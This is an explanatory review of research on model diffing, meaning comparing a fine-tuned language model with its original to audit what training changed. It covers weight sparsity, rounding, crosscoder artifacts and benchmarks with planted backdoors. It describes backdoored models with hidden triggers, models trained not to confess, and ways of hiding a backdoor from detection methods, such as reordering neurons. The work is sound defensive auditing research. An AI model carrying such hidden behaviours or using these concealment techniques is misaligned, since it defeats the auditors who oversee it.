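If training changed only a few weights, there would be fewer to test. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, 6% to 15% had not changed. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread over nearly all the weight matrices.

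How many weights fine-tuning changes seems to depend more on the kind of data than on the kind of training. In one case, supervised fine-tuning on answers the model had written itself left 91% of the weights unchanged. Preference training, which Mukherjee and colleagues count as reinforcement learning, left only about 7% unchanged when the examples were unlike the model's own writing.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training with every weight frozen except those that had changed the first time. The resulting models did as well as the fully trained ones or better, scoring 41.9% against 40.3% on average in one experiment and 72.2% against 69.8% in another. They also matched the fully trained models exactly on 94.0% and 90.5% of their weights. Most of that match results from the design, because the frozen weights were those that full training had left unchanged. If these runs left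 as many weights unchanged as the corresponding public models did (81% and 77%), about two thirds of the trained weights matched in the first experiment and three fifths in the second.

The experiment shows that the frozen weights were not needed, but it has no random control, so it does not show that another selection would have failed. In Sehanobish and Lovering's experiments, training random LoRA entries with reinforcement learning sometimes produced no learning and sometimes worked almost as well as training selected ones.

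### Rounding and the missing changes

The models in this comparison store their weights in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps two to three significant digits, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. If training moves a weight of 0.001 by 0.00005, the stored value changes, but a weight of 0.1 moved by the same amount rounds back to its old value.

A single training step usually changes weights by far too little to show up after rounding. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that most weights in Qwen3-8B are between 0.001 and 0.1, while most changes in one step are between 0.0000001 and 0.000001. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compared a larger Qwen model before and after individual updates in five kinds of reinforcement learning. It found that the updates looked sparse, with few weights changing, only after the software rounded the 32-bit weights to BF16. In a coarser 8-bit format,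 only 0.07% of the weights seemed to change.

These findings concern single updates, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues compared models before and after full training. Training software commonly keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that small changes accumulate in this copy until they are large enough to show in BF16. A weight that looks unchanged after thousands of steps has therefore moved very little overall, perhaps because its changes cancelled out.

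Mukherjee and colleagues also treated differences of up to 0.00001 as no change, which made little difference for some models but raised the share of unchanged weights from 59% to 89% for one. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, counted unchanged weights using a test that allows for the number format's uneven spacing. In their set of more recent models, 36% to 92% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning. The difference between the two kinds of training is real, but its size depends on the models and the counting method.

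When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared, as one would expect if rounding had been hiding small changes. They argue that rounding does not fully explain the sparsity, because their training software accumulates changes in 32 bits. In their view, reinforcement learning consistently concentrates its changes in certain parts of a given model, and rounding makes this concentration look like sparsity.

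Their main evidence is that separate training runs change many of the same weights. The next table gives both groups' results as Jaccard indices, corrected for chance. The last row covers seven weight matrices in one block of a 1.5-billion-weight model.

| What differed between runs | Overlap | Chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed (Mukherjee and colleagues) | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Data (Mukherjee and colleagues) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
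| Seed, data and algorithm (Mukherjee and colleagues) | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Data and algorithm (Zhu and colleagues) | 0.55–0.60 | 0.37–0.47 | 0.24–0.29 |

After correction, the agreement between runs is modest, although Zhu and colleagues describe the changes as "highly consistent across runs". Changing only the random seed replaced about 40% of the weights in the changed set.

Rounding could produce some of this overlap by itself. Runs that start from the same model start with the same small weights, and a change to a small weight is less likely to be rounded away. The visible changes would therefore overlap more than chance predicts even if the underlying changes were unrelated. Neither group's chance baseline accounts for this, because both treat every weight in a matrix as equally likely to change. Comparing only weights of similar size would show how much overlap remains.

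If a weight's stored value is the same before and after fine-tuning, it can't have caused a new behaviour, so an audit can rule it out regardless of why it stayed the same. That still leaves 4% to 64% of the weights as candidates, which is hundreds of millions or more in a large model.

### Features that only looked new

Some diffing methods compare the models' internal activity instead of their weights. One such method uses a crosscoder, a separate network that learns a dictionary of features shared by two models. Each feature ideally stands for one concept, such as "the user has said something false", and has a separate direction in each model's internal states. For each input, the crosscoder represents both models' states as combinations of a few features, with each feature at the same strength in both. If a feature's direction in the old model has zero length, the feature appears to be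 new.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that most such features were not new. They trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and it labelled 3,176 features as existing only in the chat model. They traced the errors to the training objective, which penalizes each feature by

strength × (length of old direction + length of new direction)

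If a concept is present but weak in the old model, describing it there may increase the penalty more than it reduces the error, so training shrinks the concept's direction in that model to zero. Splitting a shared concept into two features, one for each model, adds no more penalty than keeping it as one. The crosscoder can then list the same concept once as new and once as lost.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues took each supposedly new feature's direction in the chat model and calculated the multiple of it that best explained the base model's states. They divided this by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. To distinguish the two errors, they applied the check separately to the part of the base model's states that the crosscoder had described with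 other features and to the part it had not described.

They then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text and has no penalty on length. Most of the features it labelled as new passed the check. To test whether these features mattered, they added some of them to the base model's internal states, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and compared the predictions with the chat model's own. Over the first nine answer tokens they measured, the half of the features ranked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed 6%. With the original crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half.

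This resembles the copying half of the swap test, with an equally large selection for comparison. But the researchers closed as much of the gap as the best features did, or slightly more, with a much simpler method. They replaced the base model's states with the chat model's only at the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. The crosscoder also cannot distinguish a newly learned concept from an old one that the model now uses in different situations. In a follow-up post, *what we learned trying to diff base and chat models*, the researchers suggest that simpler dictionaries, trained on the chat model alone or on the difference between the models, might work even better.

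### Traces of narrow training

Narrow fine-tuning can be much easier to detect. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues studied 33 models, each trained for one unusual purpose, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in internal states. When they translated this average difference into words, many of the words concerned the training topic.

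An AI agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Both agents did worse at describing the training in detail. The agent with the results earned one of the top two grades for 30% of the models, and the agent without them did so for 1%.

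The researchers also tested whether the difference mattered. While running a fine-tuned model, they reset its internal state to the original model's along the direction of the average difference and left every other direction unchanged. The model became worse at predicting its own training data, while resetting it along differences between randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect. This undoing test has a suitable control. It shows that the direction helps the model predict its training texts, but it doesn't show that the direction causes each of the unusual behaviours.

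On ordinary text, the same intervention improved the predictions of two of the three models. The traces therefore seem to be partly overfitting, in which a model has learned to expect its training topic everywhere. Adding an equal amount of ordinary text to the training data stopped the agents from reliably identifying even the topic. The false beliefs also weakened, considerably in a Llama model and less in the other two. Broad training of the kind that produces a chat assistant left little or no trace. A method that does well on narrowly trained models may therefore do much worse on the updates that companies release.

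### Tests with planted behaviours

Several groups have tested diffing methods on models whose new behaviour they already knew. Kassem and colleagues used ten narrowly trained models. They explain that an ordinary crosscoder tends to miss narrow changes because a small, rare difference contributes little to its training objective. Their version adds a term for the difference between the models. It matched the averaging method and outperformed other methods based on feature dictionaries. As part of their evidence, they show that adding a feature's direction to a model produces the behaviour. This means the direction is sufficient to produce the behaviour, though other directions might be too.

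*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* compares methods based on weights, internal states and outputs on the same models. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B to have one of five backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger. One model brings up whales when it sees a code word, and another takes a negative view of Elon Musk whenever he is mentioned. They trained one of the backdoors in two ways, which gave six models, and trained a second version of each to act like the original when the trigger was absent, making 12. Each method produced ranked lists of words and was scored by the rank of a word that named the behaviour.

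The best method took the main directions of the weight difference and estimated which words each would promote after passing through the later layers. It ranked a correct word in its top ten for 11 of the 12 models. Kocher and colleagues' output comparison did as well as any other method on the ordinary backdoors. However, both the output comparison and the comparison of internal states did much worse on the models trained to behave normally without the trigger, because both rely on traces in ordinary text.

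Reordering the neurons hid the backdoor from the weight-based methods, and so did training only the weights that read from the model's main stream of information, not those that write to it. Comparisons of outputs and internal states still detected the backdoor in both cases, but no method detected the change under every attempt to hide it.

The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. These controls showed that two apparent successes had not detected a backdoor. In one case, a method for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as highly in the control model, where the trigger had no effect. The method had detected that the trigger appeared in training, not that it caused the behaviour. Comparing a fine-tuned model only with the original model can't distinguish the two.

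It is also unclear how much diffing adds to simply questioning the model. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that having a language model describe the differences in behaviour worked about as well as a method based on internal features. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing tools in general on 56 models with hidden behaviours, reports that an AI agent did best with tools that only prompt the model and read its answers. Tools that worked well on their own often failed to help the agent.

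Differences in training may explain the apparent conflict with the 91% success rate on narrowly trained models. *AuditBench* includes models trained not to confess, and found that models trained on documents were easier to audit than those trained on example conversations. Twenty of the 33 narrowly trained models were trained on documents.

Most of these tests measure whether a method helps someone name the behaviour. An auditor who sees "whale" at the top of a list knows what to look for, but not which weight changes produce the behaviour. An auditor who knows the behaviour could collect examples of it, copy the suspected changes into the original model, undo them in the fine-tuned one, and compare the results with those of random changes of the same number and size. The five backdoored models and their training data are public, so researchers could run this test on them now.
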